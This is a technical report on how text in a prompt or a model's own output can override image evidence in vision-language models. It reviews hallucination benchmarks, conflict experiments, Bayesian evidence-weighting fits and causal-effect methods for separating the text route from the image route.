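# Text shortcuts in multimodal models and the interventions that block them

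## How an image and text become an answer

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data. This report is about vision-language models, which take an image and text and write text in reply. People use them to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. A text shortcut is a route by which text decides an answer that the image should have decided. For example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow bus and asks "What colour is the bus?", and the model answers "red" because something in the text made "red" a likely word. The rest of this section follows the bus example through the model to show how a shortcut can arise.

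### From the photo to image tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. To process a photo, the model first has to turn it into vectors of the same kind. Most current models do this with a three-part design: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for the Qwen team's own models. The image encoder divides the photo into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each. The connecting network (also called a merger, projector or adapter) converts those vectors into image tokens, which the language model can process alongside words.

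According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches. This gives 4,096 vectors, and the model averages neighbouring ones to produce 256 image tokens. The question about the bus adds fewer than ten text tokens. Qwen3-VL instead merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token. It also feeds image features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

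Some recent models drop the encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, replacing an encoder with 550 million. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large encoder-free models with downloadable weights that handle text, audio and images together. After the patches have been processed, models with and without an encoder work in much the same way.

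The language model is usually by far the largest part, and it has usually learned from text before it processes any images. In an extreme case, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) joined a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model by training only a 50-million-parameter adapter between them. The language model did not change, so it kept all the patterns it had learned from text about which words follow which. Most developers do train the parts together afterwards, but that training starts with a language model that already has these patterns.

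### From tokens to a word

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the standard arithmetic. The model lines up the image tokens and then the text tokens in one sequence and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer every token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it at that layer. Each layer updates it by addition:

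new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention consists of attention heads, units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' contents in those proportions. The layer's attention output is the sum over its heads. A text token can draw only on what precedes it, so when the photo comes first, the question tokens can collect information from the photo, but the photo's tokens cannot collect any from the question.

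The colour of the bus can therefore reach the last position, which produces the answer, in two ways. The last token can attend to the image tokens directly, or it can get the colour from the question's word "bus", which has already picked it up from the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that a small Qwen3-VL model used the direct path to name objects and the path through the question tokens to work out spatial relations. The literature on shortcuts often refers to an image route, by which image tokens influence the output, and a text route, by which text tokens do. The distinction is complicated because text tokens can carry information from the image.

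At the end, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose "yellow" has a logit of 4, "red" 2 and "white" 1, and all other tokens have negligible probabilities. The probabilities of these three are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the answer is "yellow". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one answer in nine would be "red". Many systems also divide the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax, and a temperature of 2 doubles the chance of "red" to 23%.

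A wrong answer under sampling can thus be due to chance, which is one reason experimenters often prefer greedy decoding. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use it by default in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, but they warn that long greedy answers can still differ from run to run.

The model then appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the whole computation for the next one. *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes each step as a prediction from the image, the prompt and the response so far. From the second token on, the model processes its own generated text in the same way as the user's text.

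### Where misleading text comes from

The prompt is the most visible source of text shortcuts. If a user asks "What shade of red is this bus?" about a bus that isn't red, the question adds a false premise to the sequence, and "crimson" fits the sentence better than a correction does.

Text the model has generated itself can have the same effect. Suppose a model is describing a photo of a bus that is not from London, and has written "The bus, a classic London double-decker, is painted". The next word is likely to be "red" whatever the photo shows, so the first error has made a second one probable. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a caption for an image of a plate of broccoli came to include a fork that wasn't there in this way.

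The remaining source is the language prior, which is the model's expectation about an answer before it takes the image into account. It comes from associations in the training text and does not appear in the sequence. School buses in American writing are yellow, so the prior favours "yellow" even when the image shows a school bus painted blue. When the bus is yellow, the same prior gives the right answer, so nobody notices it.

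In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much of a model's performance comes from text alone. They replaced each image with a uniform grey one of the same size and recorded how well the model still predicted the accompanying text. They call the resulting score the "image-blind loss". It is measured in nats, a unit of log-probability, and lower is better. On document images, the loss of a small encoder-free model with the real image fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats between one billion and 40 billion training tokens, but greying out the image never raised it by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the progress was therefore in language, which a developer could not have known from the loss curve alone. With a ready-trained encoder in front of the same language model, the image accounted for 47% of the image-blind loss on such documents. Production-scale encoder-free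 models such as Gemma 4 12B also use the image far more than the small ones did, so the heavy reliance on text comes from early or small-scale training, not from the encoder-free design itself.

### When relying on text is legitimate

Every model must rely on text to answer a question, since the question is text. Whether that reliance is legitimate or spurious depends on whether the answer should change when the image changes. If a photo of a yellow bus is replaced with one of a green bus and the wording stays the same, the answer to "What colour is the bus?" should become "green". A model that still answers "yellow" is relying on the text spuriously. The answer to "What is the word 'bus' short for?" should stay the same, so a model can legitimately ignore the photo when answering it.

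An answer is grounded when it depends on what the image shows and agrees with it. A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Some answers are neither. A model that calls every school bus yellow, whatever the image shows, is usually right, but its answers are not grounded. Accuracy on ordinary photos cannot reveal this, because the answer the model would guess from the text alone matches the photo. Salazar and colleagues tested for this by asking their questions without the image. On their tests with four possible positions, the model scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing would give, so its good scores with the image must have come from using the image.

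A model avoids a text shortcut if its answer depends on the image, even when the visual information passes through text tokens. For example, the colour of a bus in a photo may reach the answer through the token "bus". A green bus still leads the model to answer "green", so this is not a shortcut.

Accurate text about the image is a harder case. Osaka and colleagues showed a Qwen2.5-VL model computer-drawn scenes and asked how many objects of a certain colour they contained. In one condition, they added a written list of every object and its attributes, but not the count. Blocking the answer's access to the image then did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy when the list omitted the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of equal length. Relying on the full list was sensible because it was correct and contained the information needed to answer the question. If the scene changed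 but the list did not, the same behaviour would be a shortcut, because the question would still be about the picture.

### Ablation and activation patching

Swapping the image shows that the text determined an answer, but not which part of the network is responsible. Researchers mainly use two techniques to find that part.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. A variant called attention knockout blocks attention between chosen sets of tokens. If turning off an attention head changes the model's answer from the wrong "red" to the correct "yellow", that head contributed to the error.

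Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes to match that run. The experimenter runs the model on an image of a green bus and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the image of the yellow bus with the same question and replaces some hidden states with the saved ones. If the answer becomes "green", the inserted states carried the colour.

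*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends patching between two matched inputs, because this isolates the parts that handle the difference between them. Ablating a component disturbs everything it does, including work unrelated to buses. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss.

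Salazar and colleagues patched the question tokens with hidden states from a different photo. On natural photos, 97% of the object names still followed the image tokens, though the test was small (61 pairs). The model was therefore using the direct path from the image tokens to the last token. Yet accuracy did not drop when they blocked the last token's attention to the image, because the model used the copy of the information in the question tokens instead. Ablation thus showed that the model could answer without the direct path, even though patching had shown that it normally used it. Attention weights are even weaker evidence. Osaka and colleagues point out that a fall in attention to the image need not mean that cutting the image off would reduce accuracy by less.

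### POPE and CHAIR

Researchers test most methods for blocking text shortcuts on one of two measures of object hallucination. Both rely on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The standard version has 500 images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

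- The random split picks them at random. For the bus photo this might give a toaster.
- The popular split takes the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this photo lacks, perhaps a chair.
- The adversarial split takes the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones present, so a bus might bring a question about a traffic light.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the adversarial split as targeting reliance on language priors. This split is also the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, correctly answered 89% of the random questions, 81% of the popular ones and 74% of the adversarial ones.

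The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model can score an F1 of 67% by always answering "yes", because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. One of the five models did this on two of the splits.

Some of the labels are also wrong or ambiguous. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average F1 dropped to tenth. Many models already answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room to show an improvement. *DASH* (2025) proposes a harder replacement, built from photos for which several models had already wrongly answered "yes".

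POPE is also limited as a test of text shortcuts. Its questions contain no false claims, and its answers are one word long, so the model can't be misled by text it has already generated. POPE can therefore test only the language prior, and even then a wrong "yes" may only mean that the model mistook one object for another.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, scores free-form captions instead. It uses a list of synonyms to match a caption's words to the 80 object types, then checks those objects against the photo's labels and the captions people wrote for it. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that name at least one absent object. CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that refer to absent objects.

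Two captions show how CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I are calculated. The first, from the original paper, is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo without a bench. It mentions three objects: a person, a phone and the absent bench. The second, for the bus photo, is "A yellow bus on a wet street". It mentions one object, the bus, since "street" is not among the 80 types. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIR-S is 50%, and one of the four object mentions is wrong, so CHAIR-I is 25%.

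If the second caption had said "A red bus", both scores would have been the same. CHAIR does not measure colours, counts or positions, and standard POPE questions do not cover them, so neither would detect the error in the running example.

CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can score well by saying little. Its scores depend on how the instruction is worded, too. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the captions of LLaVA, an early open model, grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. An intervention can therefore improve CHAIR scores just by shortening captions, without grounding them any better in the image.

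POPE and CHAIR test different paths through the network. When Qian and colleagues blocked all attention from the output tokens to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every split, presumably because the question tokens had already collected the image information needed for a yes or no answer. But hallucination in captions increased, with CHAIR-S rising from 52.2% to 62.4% and CHAIR-I from 14.6% to 32.4%. A method that strengthens the link between output and image could therefore improve captions a good deal while barely changing POPE accuracy.

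## How often text overrides the image

Researchers test how a model responds to a prompt that contradicts the picture by pairing an image with text that supports a different answer and recording which answer the model gives. POPE can't measure this. Some models follow the wrong text more than 80% of the time, while others answer from the image even when the question is about the text.

### True, false and irrelevant text

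In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about images. The images were everyday photos (from the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents (DocVQA), figures from maths problems (MathVista) and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to name. They asked each question with three kinds of text in turn, which were matching text that supported the right answer, corrupted text that supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text that had nothing to do with the image or the question. For the bus photo, a corrupted text might be "A red bus is waiting at the stop", followed by "What colour is the bus?" The prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors.

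Corrupted text cost most of the models a large part of their accuracy, as this selection shows:

| Model | Photos, no added text | Photos, corrupted text | Documents, no added text | Documents, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 85% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 91% | 58% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76% | 49% | 74% | 38% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 64% | 15% |
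| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 54% | 10% |

All ten models date from 2024, so the figures describe an older generation. The models varied widely in how often text overrode the image, and their ordinary accuracy didn't predict this. Qwen2-VL-7B was more accurate than Claude Sonnet on both kinds of image, but lost that lead when false text was added.

Deng and colleagues also computed a text preference ratio. They took the questions that a model answered differently from the image alone and from the text alone, then counted how often it kept each answer when given both. The ratio is the text answers' share of all the answers it kept. With corrupted text on photos, it was 10% for Claude Sonnet and 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio was also 86% with matching text, so it followed false text as readily as true text. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Such answers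 presumably explain some of the 35-point drop in Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy, since its ratio was only 29%.

A phishing site can put another company's name in its HTML to mislead a system that checks brands. Inserting such names into web pages lowered Molmo-7B-D's accuracy from 87% to 41% but did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

Larger language models reduced the preference for text somewhat. When the text accompanying photos was corrupted, the text preference ratio was 86% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, 74% for the 13-billion version and 68% for the 34-billion version. Even the largest version's answers still matched the false text about two times in three. Prompts about where to focus had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when the prompt told it to focus on the image.

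In Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, putting the text before the image increased reliance on all three kinds of text. Deng and colleagues suspect the cause is a positional bias inherited from the language model. Another possible reason is that image tokens can take up the content of a false sentence that precedes them.

They also offer a theoretical explanation for the overall bias toward text. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, their upper bound on expected error with images contains a term proportional to N/(N+M), and N is usually far larger than M. This explanation is only suggestive, because the bound does not determine which source a model follows when the text and image disagree.

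### Models that follow the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as "This is an image of a deer" with a picture of something else. They asked four models of about seven billion parameters to report what the image showed in some cases and what the caption said in others. The models chose from a short list that included both answers.

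InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when the question was about the caption, mostly because they named what was in the picture instead. This is the reverse of a text shortcut, so the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues report can't be a general property of models that join an image encoder to a language model.

The rate can also vary within one model, depending on the images. Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported what the image showed for 92% of the photos in Pascal VOC, a standard set of object photographs, but for only 35% of those in CIFAR-10 and 31% in CIFAR-100. When asked about the captions of the CIFAR images, it was right 98% of the time. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they may have given the model less information than the captions did. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) also reports that most of the models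 tested clearly favour one source, often the text.

These experiments count how often a model follows the text and how often it follows the image when the two conflict. They can't show whether a model follows a caption because it gives captions too much weight or because the caption was the clearer evidence.

### Separating evidence from weight

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. They borrowed the method from research on human perception, which shows that people who see one thing and hear or feel another tend to trust whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

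Each of the 2,765 examples combines a question, an image and a passage that supports a different answer from the image. In one, the image shows a green traffic light and the passage describes red ones. To weaken each source, the experiment used six levels of image blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the passage's words with random ones. Combining these levels gave 36 conditions per example. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

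For each condition they computed a log-odds score:

s = log [ P(text answer) / P(image answer) ]

A score of 0 means that the model finds the two answers equally likely. A score of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of the text answer when only these two are possible, and a score of −1 to 27%. (They average each answer's log-probability over its tokens, so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage.)

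More blur smoothly shifted the score towards the text answer, and more word noise shifted it smoothly towards the image answer. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on RealworldQA, a set of real-world scenes. Even the mildest blur reversed its preference on documents, presumably because blur makes small print unreadable.

To explain these shifts, Barua and colleagues measured the same score with less information. With only the question, it gives the prior, which is the language prior expressed as a number. With the question and the passage it gives a text score, and with the question and the image an image score. Subtracting the prior from each leaves the evidence that each source adds:

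eT = text score − prior

eV = image score − prior

The image normally favours its own answer, so eV is usually negative.

Bayes' rule then predicts the score when the model has both sources. The log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it, plus the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. If the passage and the image are independent once the answer is fixed, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, which gives s = prior + eT + eV. An ideal observer would follow this rule. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues give each source its own weight:

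s = prior + βT·eT + βV·eV

The weights stay the same for all examples in a dataset, while the evidence varies from one example to the next.

For instance, Qwen3.5-4B's averages on clean RealworldQA examples are −0.10 for the prior, 4.77 for the text evidence and −1.65 for the image evidence. With fitted weights of 0.48 for text and 0.71 for vision, the text contributes about 2.3 and the image about −1.2. Adding the prior gives a total of about 1.0, so the model favours the text answer even though its weight for visual evidence is about one and a half times its weight for textual evidence.

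The balance on each dataset depends on the ratio of the weights multiplied by the ratio of the evidence:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Text weight ÷ vision weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| VQAv2 | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| RealworldQA | 0.68 | 2.88 | 1.94 |

A product above 1 means the text contributes more than the image. From documents to real-world scenes, the weight ratio hardly changes but the evidence ratio doubles, and the model goes from a near tie to following the text. The image has a narrow lead on documents, but the average prior of 0.17 in favour of the text answer is enough to cancel it.

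GLM-4.6V-Flash also weights vision more heavily on every dataset, with text-to-vision ratios of 0.56 to 0.65. The ratios run from 0.96 to 1.27 for Gemma3-4B and from 1.06 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For all four models, the clean text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the clean image. A model can therefore follow text strongly while giving it little or no extra weight.

### Testing the rule against its rivals

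A formula with adjustable weights can fit data without describing anything real, so Barua and colleagues made the test harder. They fitted the weights only on conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the scores of new examples in which both were. They compared five rules by R², the share of the variation in scores that a rule accounts for:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
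|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the more confident single source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with equal weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add it with two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also let text and image evidence interact | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit the prior's weight and a constant, without interaction | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The first rule fails badly, which is good evidence that the models blend text and image instead of choosing one. The gap between the second and third rules shows that the weights are needed. Adding more flexibility barely helps, even though attention could in principle mix the two in far more complicated ways.

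The weights, which were fitted on blurred images and scrambled words, also worked for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels and rewrote passages to be vaguer. In one series, they rewrote a passage naming a ski brand in stages until it described a skier without mentioning any brand. The original weights predicted the new scores almost as well as freshly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

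The rule fitted at least as well in larger versions of three of the models. The weight on text relative to vision was lower in Gemma3-12B (0.80 to 0.90) than in Gemma3-4B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted text and vision almost equally, and the relative weight barely differed between the two sizes of Qwen3.5. This partly explains why Deng and colleagues found that size helps a little, though two sizes per family is limited evidence.

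There are several reasons for caution. The evidence ratio partly reflects the test's design, because the passage states its answer outright while the image needs interpreting. Barua and colleagues also shrank every image to about 0.28 megapixels. The original document scans averaged 4.2 megapixels, so shrinking them must have weakened the visual evidence on documents. The prior fits the theory less well than the evidence does. When they let the prior's weight vary, it came out near 1 for three models, as Bayes' rule requires, but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5. The score also compares two prepared answers. When the models reasoned before choosing between those answers, their choice agreed with the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options did not change the choice.

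Within those limits, the result changes what an intervention needs to do. A sharper image or a better encoder should help if text overrides the image because the image evidence is weak. If the cause is instead that the model overweights text, weakening the text route is the more natural remedy. The fitted weights describe the model's behaviour but do not locate any component of the network that applies them.

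In some of the 36 conditions, following the text is not a mistake. When the photo is blurred beyond recognition, for example, the passage may be the best evidence available.

### Answers that survive a blurred image

Text can also decide an answer when nothing in the prompt contradicts the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for such cases by blurring only the part of the image that the question is about. Software finds the object named in the question, outlines it and blurs it. If it can't find the object, it blurs the whole image. The Visual Sensitivity Index then measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

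VSI = KL( P(next token | image, question) ‖ P(next token | blurred image, question) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero if the blur changes nothing. Suppose the model initially gives the answers to the bus question probabilities of 84% for "yellow", 11% for "red" and 4% for "white". If blurring the bus changes these to 78%, 16% and 6%, the index is about 0.01, and if it changes them to 60%, 30% and 10%, the index is about 0.14. Zhang counts anything below 0.05 as insensitive.

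Across six models and three benchmarks, including POPE, between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive. The models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3, Qwen3-VL and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The same samples tended to be insensitive across models (average rank correlation 0.40), so the cause lies partly in the questions and images.

Those percentages don't prove that models mostly ignore images. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of samples stayed below the threshold, so the model nearly always used the image in some way. An answer that doesn't change when an object is blurred may still be grounded in the image, because a blurred bus is still a large yellow shape on a road, and the rest of the scene often reveals what the object is.

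Zhang argues that the information gets lost between the encoder and the language model. On 83 insensitive samples, a simple classifier applied to each model's image encoder distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of them. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the samples were ones on which Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed, so its top answer could hardly have changed often. Detecting blur is also a different task from answering the question, and a correct "yes" should stay "yes" while the object remains recognisable.

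Low sensitivity sometimes goes with error. Among Qwen3-VL's POPE answers, the least sensitive fifth had an error rate of 10.5% and the most sensitive fifth had none. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, the pattern reversed, with 15% errors in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. The index worked best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice maths and science questions, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower index than a randomly chosen right one about 85% and 87% of the time, though the tests had only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on maths, the AUROC was 0.29, worse than chance. On the three perceptual benchmarks, the model's ordinary confidence predicted errors best in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang therefore recommends using the index only in combination with other signals.

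### False alarms on a construction site

A more controlled way to test whether an answer depends on the image is to change only the fact that should decide it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tests this on the task of warning when a worker is close enough to an excavator to be hit. Zhou edited photos of building sites into 355 pairs that differed only in where a single worker stood, near the machine or well away from it. The prompt asked whether the visible worker was inside or close to the excavator's operating zone, and allowed only HAZARD or SAFE as an answer.

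Distance made little difference to the models' answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 85% of the near scenes and 76% of the far ones. Even in the quarter of far scenes where the worker was most distant, it answered HAZARD 66% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD for every scene, near or far.

Yet both models' scores and hidden states partly reflected the worker's position. Qwen gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the far scene in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. A classifier trained on their hidden states separated near from far scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own answer scores.

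Zhou then removed the worker. Qwen's alarm rate dropped to 11%, which shows that the worker's presence was driving the alarms. Qwen's average preference for HAZARD over SAFE, in logits, was −0.79 with no worker, about 0.7 with a distant worker and about 1.3 with a near one. Adding a worker anywhere had 2.4 times the effect of moving that worker into danger. In InternVL the ratio was 3.2, but the model still answered HAZARD every time with no worker because its score was already so high.

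The problem also appeared in unedited photos. In a set of 140 that all showed both a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 real violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. A benchmark whose safe photos often lack a worker or an excavator would hide this failure, because a model could score well just by checking whether both are present.

The prompt mentions a worker, an excavator and a hazard, so Zhou tested whether these words were causing the false alarms by setting the vectors of selected prompt words to zero. This increased the false alarms. In this setup, which used lower-resolution images, Qwen flagged 88% of far scenes with the full prompt, 99% without "visible worker", and all of them without the words for both worker and excavator. Removing all the words that described the task left almost no difference between near and far scenes, while removing equally many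 words from a neutral sentence had little effect. The prompt words were helping the model use the image, and without them it defaulted to answering HAZARD.

Zhou attributes the errors to a learned association between danger and workers appearing together with excavators. That is plausible for Qwen, but it is an unusual kind of text shortcut because it applies only after the model has recognised a worker in the image. The experiments also don't establish whether the model learned the association from text alone or from captioned pictures. InternVL's behaviour is closer to a pure language prior, since it answers HAZARD whatever the image shows. A model that miscounts because the question overstates the number of objects is making a different kind of error, caused by false content in the prompt.

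### Models that also take audio and video

Many newer models, called omni-modal models, accept sound and video as well as text and images. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on 1,000 examples in which a sentence, an image and a sound clip each pointed to a different answer. The models were asked what each example was mainly about and had to choose from those three answers.

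Eight of the ten models chose the image's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image's answer in 72% of cases and the text's in 7%. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 each chose the text's answer in 52% of cases, but both favoured the image when there was no sound clip. No model chose the audio's answer in more than 21% of cases.

The results show that several recent models don't favour text by default. Yan and colleagues present this as a break with the text dominance of earlier models, but the tests differ. Deng and colleagues asked about the image, so following the text was an error, whereas Yan and colleagues' question has no wrong choice among the three inputs. Yan and colleagues also didn't run older image-and-text models on their test, and Hua and colleagues had already found an image preference in InstructBLIP, a 2023 model.

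Text overrides sound more often. Wang, Deng and colleagues found in *When Audio and Text Disagree* that audio-language models strongly favour the text when the two conflict. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, compared 57,602 audio-text conflicts in eight languages with conflicts between two texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually didn't follow the text, but it did so in 16.6% of the audio-text conflicts, compared with 1.6% for the corresponding error between two texts with the same cues about reliability. Poor audio recognition doesn't explain the difference, because the model was more accurate from audio alone (97.2%) than from transcripts (93.9%). In Barua and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a low weight on audio than weak audio evidence, although nobody has fitted their rule to sound.

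For video, Yan and colleagues used AVHBench, which asks about either the sound or the pictures of a clip when the other may mislead. They trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states to predict which kind of input the model would follow. In three models, the classifier tended to predict a stronger preference for the misleading input when the answer was hallucinated, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.89. They describe this preference as a cause of hallucination, but they did not test whether changing it would stop the hallucinations.

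Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *OmniDPO* that text still tends to dominate in omni-modal models. By text they mean the priors these models learn from text, whereas Yan and colleagues varied a sentence in the prompt. A model could ignore a caption that contradicts its video and still report a bark just because the video shows a dog.

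## Separating the text route from the image route

To block a text shortcut without blocking useful text, researchers need to define the shortcut as a path from the text to the answer, separate from the paths that carry visual information. Counting how often text overrides the image does not identify this path. Causal graphs provide a definition that suits models with separate branches for text and images, but it fits current transformers poorly because their question tokens also carry information from the image.

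### Direct and indirect effects

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) draws a graph for visual question answering with four variables: the question, the image, a fused representation that combines them, and the answer. The question and the image each have one arrow to the fused representation and another directly to the answer. The fused representation also has an arrow to the answer. A text shortcut is the direct arrow from the question to the answer.

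Suppose a user uploads a photo of a school bus painted blue and asks "What colour is the bus?" The direct arrow from question to answer makes "yellow" more likely, because most school buses in the training data were yellow, while the path through the fused representation makes "blue" more likely.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) uses a medical example to explain how to measure such paths. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference in outcome between taking it and not taking it, when patients use aspirin as they normally would. Its natural direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only because of the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin, the natural direct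 effect is zero even though the drug cures the patient.

In a model that answers questions about images, the fused representation takes the place of the aspirin. Let S(q, k) be the score of an answer given the question q and the fused representation k, and let q* and k* be their values when the model has neither a question nor an image. Leaving out the direct arrow from the image for simplicity, the effects are:

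total effect = S(q, k) − S(q*, k*)

natural direct effect = S(q, k*) − S(q*, k*)

total indirect effect = total effect − natural direct effect = S(q, k) − S(q, k*)

For example, imagine a model that scores each answer by multiplying two numbers. One is a fused score, based on the image and the question together, and the other is the answer's plausibility given the question alone. With no input, every answer has a fused score of 1 and a plausibility of 0.5. For the blue bus, the (invented) numbers are:

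| Answer | Fused score | Plausibility | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.5 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| blue | 4.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| bus | 5.0 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 0.20 |

The full score for "yellow" is 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25. With the question but no fused information, the score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and with no input it is 0.5. The total effect is 1.75, of which 0.4 is direct. An ordinary model picks "yellow", which has the largest total effect, while picking the largest total indirect effect gives "blue".

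Using the fused score alone would be simpler, but this model would then answer "bus", which isn't a colour. Niu and colleagues distinguish "bad" language bias, such as assuming that bananas are yellow, from "good" language context, such as knowing that the answer must be a colour. The total indirect effect keeps some of the good context because it measures what the fused information adds while the question is still present. This advantage depends on multiplying the fused score by plausibility. If the model added them instead, the question's contribution would cancel out.

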